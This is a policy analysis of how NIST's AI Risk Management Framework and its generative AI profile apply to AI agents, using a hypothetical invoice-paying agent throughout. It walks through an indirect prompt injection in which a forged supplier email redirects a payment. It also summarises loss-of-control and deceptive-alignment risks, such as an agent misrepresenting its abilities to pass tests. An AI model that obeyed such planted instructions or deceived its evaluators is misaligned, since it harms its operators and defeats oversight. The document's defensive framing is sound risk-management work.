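# Extending NIST AI Risk Management Profiles to Agentic AI

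## The NIST framework, its generative AI profile, and what agents add

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST is not a regulator, so it does not inspect firms that adopt the framework or punish those that ignore it. It wrote the framework for every industry and every kind of AI system, from credit-scoring models to chatbots, so the wording is general and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

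NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility. Map covers the setting in which a system will work and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing, metrics and tracking. Manage covers the response, which may mean reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk.

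Each function breaks down into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. A subcategory states an outcome and leaves the means open. For instance, an organisation meets Govern 1.7 when it has procedures for retiring AI systems safely, and a hospital and a bank could both meet it with almost entirely different procedures. That makes the framework durable, but a risk officer deploying a particular system will not learn from the subcategory which steps to take.

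NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the official profile for generative AI, defines a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile lists the subcategories that matter most for its subject and describes what meeting them would involve, without changing the framework itself. Some profiles cover a single sector, but NIST calls the generative AI profile cross-sectoral because firms in every sector use the technology. Organisations outside NIST can also write profiles, and several have now done so for AI agents.

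### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) in July 2024, after an executive order from President Biden directed it to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The order defined generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data in order to "generate derived synthetic content", such as text, images, audio and video. The profile starts from twelve risk areas that NIST considers either unique to generative AI or made worse by it.

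| Risk area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or inference of personal data |
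| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resource costs of training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups, amplified stereotypes, output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, needless aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation at scale |
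| Information security | Help for attackers, and new weaknesses in the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Unlicensed copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, among others |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has vetted or can trace |

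The rest of the profile's main text consists of more than 200 suggested actions, in tables that follow the framework's subcategories. The first entry under Govern 1.7, which covers retiring systems, has the code GV-1.7-001, where GV stands for Govern, 1.7 is the subcategory and 001 is a running number. The action is to put protocols in place to ensure that "GAI systems are able to be deactivated when necessary" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). NIST lists the relevant risk areas next to the action, here information security and the value chain, and the people involved below the table, here those who deploy, operate and monitor the system. The entry is slightly more concrete than the subcategory, but a firm must still decide who may switch the system off, how quickly, and what happens to the work in progress.

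NIST did not present the list as complete and wrote that additions would come in later revisions. It included only risks for which evidence existed at the time, leaving out speculative ones that "more advanced, future GAI systems" might bring. The profile gives actions for only some of the subcategories, and the general actions in the AI RMF and its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, still apply to generative AI. Any fair test of the profile against agents has to account for these limits.

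### What counts as an agent

Generative AI in the profile's sense produces content, whereas an agent uses a generative model to act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains NIST's current definition. It defines an agent as a system that can interact with its surroundings, take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". An agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions at its own discretion. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

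NIST now writes SI, for "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use that term instead of AI in official documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the same systems that the statutory term AI already covers, and does not require agencies to revise older documents. The order is probably also why the NIST body that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed the October advice as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

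The AI RMF does not define agents separately. In *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) point out that agents fall under NIST's general definition of an AI system, which covers machines that generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". They consider this a defect. On their account, a system is an agent if it runs in a loop in which the model proposes a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, repeating until the task ends. In their view, a framework that treats autonomy as a scale from fully manual to fully automatic therefore misses a change in how the system is built.

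They are right about the loop, and NIST's October wording, which includes scaffolding and tools, comes much closer to describing it than the 2023 definition does. But the 2023 definition still covers agents, because a payment that a system makes without asking anyone is a decision that influences a real environment. The AI RMF therefore applies to agents, but it contains nothing specific to them.

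Suppose a manufacturer has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order, updates the ledger and pays through an interface with the firm's bank. It can also call two sub-agents, one to extract figures from scanned invoices and one to check suppliers' details against the firm's records. The model may well be the same one that an employee uses in a chat window to draft letters. The differences are the software around the model, the logins that software holds, and the lack of human review before the agent pays. An employee using the chat assistant has a chance to notice a misread invoice, but the agent would pay it. NIST, NSA and CISA include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of what can happen when an agent oversteps its bounds.

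In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that writes security guidance, argued in its draft Agentic Profile that the Generative AI Profile does not fit agents. It objected that NIST's profile concentrates on content, has no model of actions, omits multi-step planning, and provides no security for the channels that carry instructions to an agent. The text of NIST's profile supports some of these criticisms better than others.

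### Content

NIST's generative AI profile concentrates on content. At least six of its twelve risk areas concern what a system produces: weapons information, confabulation, dangerous content, disinformation, infringing copies and abusive imagery. The public working group whose discussions informed the profile limited itself to four subjects, one of which was content provenance, or tracing where content came from and who has altered it. About one in six of the actions under Govern, Map and Measure mention provenance.

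Some of these actions would be just what an agent's operator needs if they did not end by focusing on content provenance. In action MP-2.2-002, NIST advises organisations to watch how a system interacts with external networks and to look for harmful side effects, "particularly where content provenance might be compromised". But the payables agent's job is mostly traffic with outside networks, and the firm worries about where its money and data end up. The focus is even odder in action MS-4.2-004, which has organisations record each time a human operator or another system overrides the AI's decisions. That log would be very useful for an agent that pays bills, but NIST then has organisations check whether the overrides had to do with provenance.

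The profile emphasizes content because the order told NIST to write about generative AI, which in mid-2024 mostly meant systems that people asked for text and pictures. Leaving agents aside doesn't make it a worse guide to content risks. But a firm can run into trouble if it treats the profile as a complete checklist for a system with access to a bank account. NIST warned against reading it that way when it referred users to the AI RMF and the Playbook for everything else.

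### Actions

The complaint about actions is more fundamental because it concerns the profile's account of how harm occurs. In most of the profile's cases, a person believes or uses a system's output, and damage follows. Confabulation, for example, is described as a risk that arises when users believe false content and act on it, as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because of a faulty summary of patient records. The harm in such cases depends on a person who could, in principle, have checked the output.

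With the payables agent, the chain is shorter. A misread figure becomes a ledger entry and then a transfer before anyone has a chance to question it. To govern such a system, a firm would want to know which actions the agent can take, through which tools and up to what amount, and which of those actions the firm could undo.

NIST comes near this subject in action GV-1.6-003, on the inventory an organisation keeps of its AI systems. Besides general information on the model and its risks, an entry might record where the data came from, known faults, who has oversight duties, any special rights in the data, and which underlying models the system uses, in which versions and with what kind of access. The manufacturer could fill in every item for its payables agent without recording that the agent can move money. Action MP-1.1-001, on a system's intended purposes, also omits tools. The factors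 it lists are internal or external use, breadth of application, fine-tuning and data sources.

There are three places where NIST did better than the complaint allows.

An agent's tools are components in its value chain, and the payables agent's model, invoice software and bank interface probably come from three different suppliers. NIST observed that when a system has many third-party parts, it may be hard to trace a fault to any one of them. This applies to agents at least as much as to chatbots. Action GV-4.2-003 has organisations include third-party plugins when they document a system's effects. Action GV-6.1-009 extends vendor vetting to programming interfaces and embedded tools, and GV-6.2-003 calls for response plans for third-party failures and regular rehearsals of those plans. These actions cover the payables agent fairly well because its set of tools is fixed. They would cover an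 agent that finds and installs its own software much less well, because a procurement office can only vet components it knows about in advance.

The profile also covers risk tiers, and the factors GV-1.3-001 lists for assigning them include dependencies between the AI and other IT or data systems, harm to public safety and "unreliable decision making capabilities". A firm that applied these factors honestly would put the payables agent in a higher tier than the letter-writing assistant, even though the two share a model. The profile does not specify what the higher tier should require of an agent in particular.

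Human-AI configuration covers how people and AI systems work together. Here NIST described automation bias, an excessive deference to automated systems, and noted that people may rely on a system more as it becomes more reliable. This description applies to agents unchanged. If a clerk has to approve the payables agent's transfers, the designer should worry first that the clerk will stop reading the proposals after two hundred correct ones.

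The profile warns that the clerk may become complacent, but its suggested actions do not follow through on this. It has no actions for Map 3.5, the AI RMF subcategory on processes for human oversight. Map 3.4, on operator proficiency, has six actions, and the first three deal with where content comes from. The profile includes a subcategory on defining oversight roles (Govern 3.2), but gives no advice under Map on which of the agent's actions should wait for the clerk.

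The profile does have a gap on actions, though a narrower one than critics suggest. Its risk areas already contain much of what is needed, but it has no place to record what a system can do, within what limits, and with whose approval.

### Plans of many steps

None of the twelve risk areas concerns a sequence of actions. The closest is a remark under confabulation that models sometimes give logical steps for a wrong answer or contradict something they generated earlier in the same exchange. That remark is about the text a model gives its reader, not a plan that a system carries out.

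In the example, a plan could go wrong if a supplier sends a scanned invoice for $1,850 and the sub-agent that extracts figures returns $18,500. The main agent finds no purchase order from that supplier for that amount, but it finds an open one for $18,600 and accepts the match as close enough. It then updates the ledger and pays. Someone who looked at any one of these outputs alone might well approve it, because the figure is a plausible invoice total, the match is within a reasonable tolerance, and the payment agrees with the ledger. The fault is visible only to someone who follows the whole run. A small chance of error at each step also adds up as runs get longer, so an agent can do well on tests of single steps and still fail often at whole tasks.

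Several of the profile's measurement actions could cover this if read broadly. NIST advised against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001), suggested observing performance in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002), and proposed verifying that a system's architecture can "handle, recover from, and repair errors" after an alarm (MS-2.6-005). A capable tester could build a sound evaluation of the payables agent from those three. But the tester would have to add the central idea of scoring whole runs instead of individual outputs, because no action under Measure includes it.

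Osmond and Jego go much further and conclude that the framework is structurally inadequate for auditing agents, which is too strong. They argue that the methods NIST calls test, evaluation, verification and validation compare a static output with a known baseline, and so break down for a system that finds a different route to its goal each time. But the manufacturer can give its agent a copy of the ledger and a dummy bank, run last month's invoices through it several hundred times, and count the wrong payments, whichever route the agent took. The baseline is the correct final state of the accounts, which an accountant can establish. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the test needs many runs, and it will still miss very rare failures.

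Their criticism does hold for the profile as a guide to practice. This is the clearest of the four gaps, but also the easiest to excuse, because in July 2024 NIST had decided to write only about risks with evidence behind them, and few firms then let a model carry out long chains of actions unattended. The profile mentions agents once under Measure, where action MS-2.7-001 lists "autonomous agents" between reverse engineering and model theft as a security concern for organisations to assess. NIST evidently saw agents there as a threat to guard against and did not consider firms that would deploy them.

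### Channels that carry instructions

The Alliance's remaining complaint is about security, mainly prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts have authority. An attacker exploits this by placing an instruction where the system is meant to receive only data. The attacker can type the instruction into the system (direct injection) or plant it in something the system is likely to retrieve later, such as a web page, shared document or email (indirect injection).

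The payables agent is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because anyone who knows its email address can write to its inbox. An attacker could send what looks like a routine invoice from an existing supplier, with a sentence telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account and the bill needs no further check. Clerks have faced the same fraud for decades, but they know that a supplier's email is a request from outside the firm, while a model may process the sentence as if the firm had written it.

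The profile's passage on information security covers both direct and indirect prompt injection, so the complaint that NIST provided nothing here is not literally true. NIST mentioned consequences for interconnected systems and reported that researchers had already used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. Action MS-2.7-007 recommends red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and lists prompt injection among the attacks to try. Action MP-2.3-005 calls for regular adversarial tests, and MS-2.7-009 for checks that security measures still work.

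These actions are all tests, however. They would show the manufacturer that a planted sentence can divert a payment, but not what to do about it. Nothing under Govern, Map or Measure advises an organisation to decide who may instruct a system, to have software verify where an instruction came from, or to block certain actions when the prompt for them arrived by email. Action MS-2.7-005 does list access controls and cryptographic signatures, which a sub-agent could use to check that a request really comes from the main agent. But NIST lists them, alongside watermarks, as ways to authenticate content.

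NIST has since moved towards the Alliance's position. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises design tenets that three NIST staff members and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published in October 2026. They describe prompt injection as untrusted input tricking an agent into expanding its own reach, and they hold that "guardrails alone are insufficient". They propose separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. In the example, the bank interface would refuse any account that the firm had not approved beforehand, so a deceived agent could attempt the transfer but it would fail. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

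The 2024 generative AI profile correctly identified this threat but lacked controls for it. That gap falls within an area NIST had already covered, and it is easier to fix than the lack of guidance on planning. Most of the fixes need no change to the AI RMF. The inventory in Govern 1.6 can list an agent's tools and spending limits as well as its models, and Map 3.5 can be used to specify when a person must approve a payment. Planning is harder to fit into the framework because the Measure subcategories refer to the performance, safety or security of "the AI system" as a whole. When a task runs for hours and passes through three agents, someone has to decide what counts as one performance.

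## Who has proposed an agentic profile, and what NIST has issued

Two organisations outside government tried to fill these gaps in early 2026. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, released a complete profile for agents in February, and the Cloud Security Alliance released a draft in March. NIST spent the year collecting comments and publishing papers on specific parts of agent security, but it does not appear to have written its own agentic profile.

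### The Berkeley profile

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers digital advertising, reports that the profile was released on 15 February 2026 and is 67 pages long. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School blog post, gives its length as 55 pages. The post criticises the profile's controls but calls it the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents.

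Five of the six researchers had worked on an earlier profile. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapted the AI RMF to models that can serve many purposes, such as large language models. They wrote mainly for the companies that develop the largest of these models and warned that firms building applications for a particular industry might need further guidance. Version 1.1, from January 2025, incorporated actions from NIST's generative AI profile and listed agents as a subject for future versions. The 2026 profile covers agents separately.

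The earlier profile would have helped the company that trained the payables agent's model much more than the manufacturer that lets the agent pay bills. Much of an agent's risk comes from the manufacturer's choices, such as which tools to connect and how much the agent may spend. The Berkeley group therefore had to write for more kinds of organisation than before.

It kept NIST's four functions and organized its guidance under NIST's subcategories. The Stanford post mentions guidance under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 (both on switching systems off), Map 3.3 (scope) and Map 3.5 (human oversight). The guidance under Map 3.5 addresses a gap in NIST's generative AI profile.

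Under Govern, the Berkeley group advises organisations to write policies specific to agents, according to PPC Land. These cover which decisions the organisation delegates, which tools an agent may use and whether it may set sub-goals. The controls should become stricter as an agent's autonomy increases. Under Map, the group sorts the risks of agents into seven categories. Under Manage, it proposes responses to each, along with monitoring and shutdown procedures.

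The advice under Measure comes closest to the whole-run testing that NIST's profile lacks. The group recommends comparing a team of agents with single agents that each do part of the same task, and comparing the results with human performance where figures exist. It also recommends testing under poor conditions, such as partial system failures, tight deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. For example, the manufacturer could switch off the sub-agent that reads scanned invoices halfway through a trial run and see whether the main agent stops or guesses the missing figures, a situation that would never arise in a test of single outputs.

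PPC Land gives the number of risk categories as seven and describes six under clear headings.

| Risk category | Examples that PPC Land reports |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Feedback loops that amplify bias; new inequality between people with good agents and people with poor ones or none |
| Privacy and security | Leaks from an agent's long-term memory; logs so complete that they amount to surveillance; one compromise that spreads to other agents |
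| Misinformation | One agent's error that other agents pick up and reuse |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Automation of several stages of an attack; personalised fraud on a large scale |
| Human-computer interaction | Less human oversight; agents that seem human and win too much trust; decisions that users cannot easily contest |
| Loss of control | Agents that act faster than people can respond, undermine containment, or acquire resources and spread |

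The site also describes risks from deceptive alignment, in which an agent misrepresents its abilities or aims in order to pass a test. These risks may be the seventh category or part of loss of control.

Several of these categories overlap with NIST's twelve risk areas, but loss of control has no counterpart there. NIST left out risks that it considered speculative in 2024, whereas the Berkeley group gave loss of control its longest set of mitigations. A payables agent is very unlikely to acquire resources and copy itself, so a manufacturer can leave that concern largely to the companies that train the most capable models. But the manufacturer does need to plan for more ordinary loss of control, such as an agent making four hundred payments before anyone opens the log.

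#### Duties

PPC Land reports that the profile assigns security duties to four groups. Model developers should build in defences that keep planning and tool use safe. Vendors should tell customers about the risks in a workflow and carry out thorough security assessments. Companies that buy agents should include agent-specific safeguards in their contracts and require vendors to disclose how autonomous a product is. Users should give clear objectives, review approval requests and act as auditors whose findings improve the oversight policy.

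Those duties are recommendations, although PPC Land often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" something. A university research centre cannot compel anyone.

The buyer's duties are probably the most useful part for a firm like the manufacturer. A vendor has a reason to answer questions before the sale, and the manufacturer will find it much harder to insist on changes once the agent is connected to the bank. The manufacturer can also enforce a term in the contract, even though the profile itself is voluntary.

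The users' duties are harder to rely on. The clerk who approves payments is supposed to give instructions, check requests and audit the arrangement. If the firm depends on the clerk to notice faults in the oversight policy, its last safeguard is the person most exposed to automation bias. Someone who does not process payments all day, such as an internal auditor, would be a better choice.

The four roles also assume that a firm buys a finished agent. If the manufacturer rents a model and writes the surrounding software itself, it is both vendor and buyer, and no outside company will assess the workflow. Barrett and colleagues addressed such cases under Govern 2.1 of the group's earlier profile, advising each organisation to take on the risk tasks for which it has substantially more information or capability than others in the value chain. The manufacturer would therefore do the vendor's assessment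 itself, because only it knows how its software connects the model to the bank.

#### Admitted limits

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley group acknowledges that organisations classify agents inconsistently, which makes it hard to give advice that holds across companies and countries. It also acknowledges that responsibility becomes harder to assign when several autonomous systems contribute to an outcome, and that comprehensive logging can become a form of continuous surveillance. Managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models, and the group expects competition and the pursuit of profit to lead some companies to spend too little on it.

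The most serious limit is measurement. The group considers many techniques underdeveloped, particularly those for behaviour that emerges when capabilities combine, for deceptive alignment and for long-term harm. Nobody can yet measure these risks well, even if a profile calls for firms to do so. NIST anticipated this problem in general terms in Measure 3.2, under which organisations should consider how they will track risks that current techniques cannot assess.

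The Berkeley group recommends limiting the damage an agent can do without waiting for better tests. Where people cannot see an agent's reasoning well enough, the group advises treating the agent as untrusted and constraining it with a closed environment, strict monitoring and limits on what it can affect. These precautions do not assume that the agent has bad intentions. A bank similarly gives a new teller a limited cash drawer because it does not yet know enough about the person. The Stanford post strongly criticizes much of the profile but supports this recommendation.

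The post mainly criticizes the group for conceding that frameworks designed around a single model are weak and then repeating their approach. Its author argues that the profile's controls suit agents that take separate, reviewable actions, while real agents plan, call tools and delegate within one continuous run. PPC Land's account only partly supports this. The profile it describes includes joint tests of several agents, limits on the information agents may share with each other, and checks on an agent's plan before it acts, none of which would make sense for a single model answering questions. The post's author also recommends their own competing catalogue of 48 controls. The criticism of particular controls may still be right, but the general charge is too broad.

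### The Cloud Security Alliance's draft

The Alliance proposed twelve extensions to the AI RMF in its draft, three for each function. Their prefixes are AG-GV for Govern, AG-MP for Map, AG-MS for Measure and AG-MG for Manage. The second half of each prefix is NIST's abbreviation for the function.

This makes the draft easy to tell apart from NIST's own text, but a firm that keeps its risk records by NIST subcategory has to add new headings for it, whereas the Berkeley advice fits under existing headings. New headings work better for subjects that the existing ones handle badly, such as testing whole runs.

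A firm that combines outside profiles should also check every subcategory number against NIST's wording, because the number is the only link between the documents. In the headings as Barrett and colleagues reproduce them, Map 3 covers a system's capabilities, intended use, benefits and costs, and Manage 3 covers risks from third parties. Mechanisms for deactivating a system come under Manage 2.4, so a team that filed its shutdown procedure under Manage 3 would put it in the part of the risk register that the procurement office handles.

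Despite their format, the Alliance's extensions have no official status, and the Alliance has labelled the document a draft. Other papers that the Alliance's Labs published in the same month carry a notice that they are unofficial, unreviewed and written with AI assistance. A firm should check whether the same is true of the draft before citing the extensions as the Alliance's position.

### NIST's own work on agents

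NIST began its work on agents with security, before either profile appeared. In August 2025 it announced a concept paper on control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and adjusts them for a particular use. The paper proposed five overlays, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together.

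Progress since then has been slow. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still described all five use cases as proposed after an update on 20 October 2026. The only outline NIST offers there for download covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. NIST released it in January 2026 for discussion at a workshop. In the October update, NIST renamed the project to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

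The agent overlays would help the manufacturer once NIST issues them, but they would cover less than a profile. NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That covers an attacker who diverts a payment or steals supplier records, but it is much less suited to an agent that has the right permissions, is not under attack and pays $18,500 on an invoice for $1,850.

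In January 2026 CAISI, NIST's AI centre, issued a request for information on securing AI agents, which put questions to the public and created no rules. Its topics included human supervision, secure development, monitoring, and threats specific to agents, according to Pillsbury, a law firm that advised clients on how to respond. NIST also asked whether its existing publications, including the AI RMF and the generative AI profile, needed extensions for agents. Comments closed on 9 March.

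A second strand concerned identity, or how a computer system can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published on 5 February, proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. According to Biometric Update, the paper drew more than 600 responses.

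On 17 February NIST brought this work together as the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars. NIST would support industry in developing agent standards and the United States in leading international standards bodies. It would encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to exchange messages with tools and each other. It would also advance research into agent security and identity. NIST gave the commercial reason that agents would spread slowly if buyers did not trust them and products from different companies could not work together.

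The initiative did not begin as a risk-management project, and only its third pillar deals directly with security. A protocol that lets the payables agent communicate with any bank in the country would serve the second pillar but make it easier for the agent's mistakes to spread. Pillsbury nevertheless expected the initiative to cover risk frameworks for agents, and warned financial institutions that NIST's voluntary guidance often influences procurement and bank supervision. NIST planned listening sessions for April with the finance, health care and education sectors.

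Two more papers followed in October. One, from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out incident practices mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although companies that deploy such agents may also use them. The other, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), presents ten principles that grew out of the identity project. According to Biometric Update, NIST plans to end that project with a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, which would give implementers much more detail than the principles do.

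### What the filings requested

The request for information drew 932 comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted over 80 substantive ones and summarised them for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The most common position was that NIST should add agent-specific profiles or overlays to the AI RMF, the SP 800-53 catalogue, the Cybersecurity Framework and its guidance on secure software development, rather than create a separate framework for agents.

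| Request | What it would involve | Examples of filers |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles or overlays for agents | Additions to existing NIST publications | Amazon, Microsoft, Information Technology Industry Council, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hitachi, USTelecom |
| Enforcement outside the model | Software with fixed rules that blocks an action whatever the model produces | Perplexity, Frontier Model Forum, Elastic, CrowdStrike |
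| Identity for each agent | A unique credential with limited permissions that an operator can revoke quickly | Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, OpenID Foundation, Cloudflare, Ericsson |
| Least privilege and isolation | Only the access a task needs, inside a closed environment | Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat, Splunk |
| Graded human oversight | More review for actions with higher stakes | ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit, Okta |
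| Shared tests and records | Common benchmarks and a public database of AI vulnerabilities | Google, Lockheed Martin, AI Policy Network |

Companies have a clear reason to favour extension, since a bank that has spent three years organising its controls around the AI RMF would rather add a chapter than start again. The commenters still thought agents were a new kind of system because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and actions taken over many steps at machine speed. Boston Consulting Group, as Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise its filing, argued that the question had moved from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. The Alliance similarly complained that NIST's generative AI profile has no model of actions.

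Commenters agreed most on indirect prompt injection, which they treated as the leading threat. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 percent of the time. Several commenters concluded that a firm cannot rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions and needs at least one fixed barrier outside the model.

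Anthropic and Microsoft argued that NIST's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm in a system it has permission to access. The October practices partly address this, because NIST, NSA and CISA define a separate kind of incident in which the agent itself is the source, with or without an attack.

These requests may be good advice, but they partly reflect what the commenters sell. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for strong agent identities. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, asked NIST to prefer one method of isolation over another. NIST also asked about security, so the responses naturally cover credentials much more than biased decisions or how a supplier can dispute a payment that an agent refused.

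Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think any one company can currently dictate the framework, because the filers work at so many different layers of the technology. They worry more that the standards process could favor one company. If NIST chose that company's design for agent identity, every other company would have to build to it, giving that company a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small ones.

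NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it too. This is a good reason to want an official agentic profile, since firms would then know which standard they are likely to face. It is also a reason for NIST not to write one too quickly.

### Whether an official agentic profile exists

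Nothing on NIST's pages indicates that it has issued an agentic profile of the AI RMF. It has an official generative AI profile, and *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page last changed in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. That profile would be organised around a sector, so it might well cover agents that run parts of a power grid, but it would not be a general guide to agents.

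NIST's papers on agents belong to families of guidance other than the AI RMF. The planned overlays draw on the SP 800-53 catalogue, and the identity project draws on identity standards. NIST, NSA and CISA mapped the October incident practices to the Cybersecurity Framework, which has its own functions and codes. A risk officer who wanted to use all of this guidance under the AI RMF would have to sort it into Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

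Specialists also treat the job as unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank work that the field still needs to do. Developing a risk management framework for agentic AI ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. A narrower project, setting rules for what agents may do when they interact with outside systems, ranked third for importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

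In its February announcement, NIST promised only "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the following months, without naming a profile or giving a date for one. A report by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), does not mention a profile either. Several websites nevertheless give the impression that an official document is nearly ready. Meta Intelligence, for instance, reports that NIST planned to release the first version of an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the fourth quarter of 2026.

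Meta Intelligence's account also differs from NIST's announcement of the initiative. It lists the three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, but NIST's pillars are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. It also reports that the initiative extends the AI RMF's four functions to agents and adopts two existing industry protocols as a baseline, but the announcement mentions neither the framework nor the protocols. NIST may have discussed an agentic profile elsewhere.

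Even if NIST publishes an interoperability profile, the title suggests that it would cover how agents connect to one another rather than how to manage their risks. For now, if a vendor tells the manufacturer that its payables agent conforms to "the NIST agentic profile", the manufacturer should ask which document the vendor means. The vendor probably means the Berkeley profile or the Alliance's draft, neither of which NIST wrote.

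## Levels of autonomy

The Berkeley group and the Cloud Security Alliance both want stricter controls for more autonomous agents, so a firm that uses either document must first grade its agent's autonomy. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. The car industry's scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car never needs a driver.

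*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without its user's involvement. By this definition, developers choose how much autonomy to allow. People often confuse autonomy with capability, access to tools, or the harm an agent could do.

Capability is what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues note that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make the same distinction by comparing agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval. They work for ExxonMobil, whose internal AI rules build on NIST's framework, and they grade each agent's capability and autonomy separately.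 The capability grade sets the highest autonomy the company will consider. Reviewers then choose a level at or below it, based on the possible impact, whether the company can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the team must redesign the application. When they tried this on one of the company's data-engineering agents, it had a high capability grade but received a lower level of autonomy.

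The weak part of this scheme is the ceiling that capability sets on autonomy. A script that pays the rent on the first of every month has almost no capability in Zheng and colleagues' sense, yet firms have let such scripts run unsupervised for decades. They themselves write that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed maximum. It would make more sense to let capability limit which tasks an agent gets, and to decide separately how closely someone supervises each task.

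Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as part of what they call agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse, write code and send email, but keeps asking its user for guidance, has low autonomy and high agency. Harm depends on what the tools affect and whether anyone can undo the result. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a firm can reverse a coding agent's changes to stored source code, but not a command that an agent has sent to a chemical process.

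### The Berkeley levels and the Alliance's tiers

| | Berkeley profile | CSA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Six, L0 to L5 | Four, Tier 1 to Tier 4 |
| Lowest | No autonomy, with a person in direct control | The least autonomous agents |
| Highest | Full autonomy, with the user as an observer | The most autonomous agents |
| How duties rise | Extra duties at L4 and L5 | Duties for each tier, with reviews yearly, quarterly or monthly |

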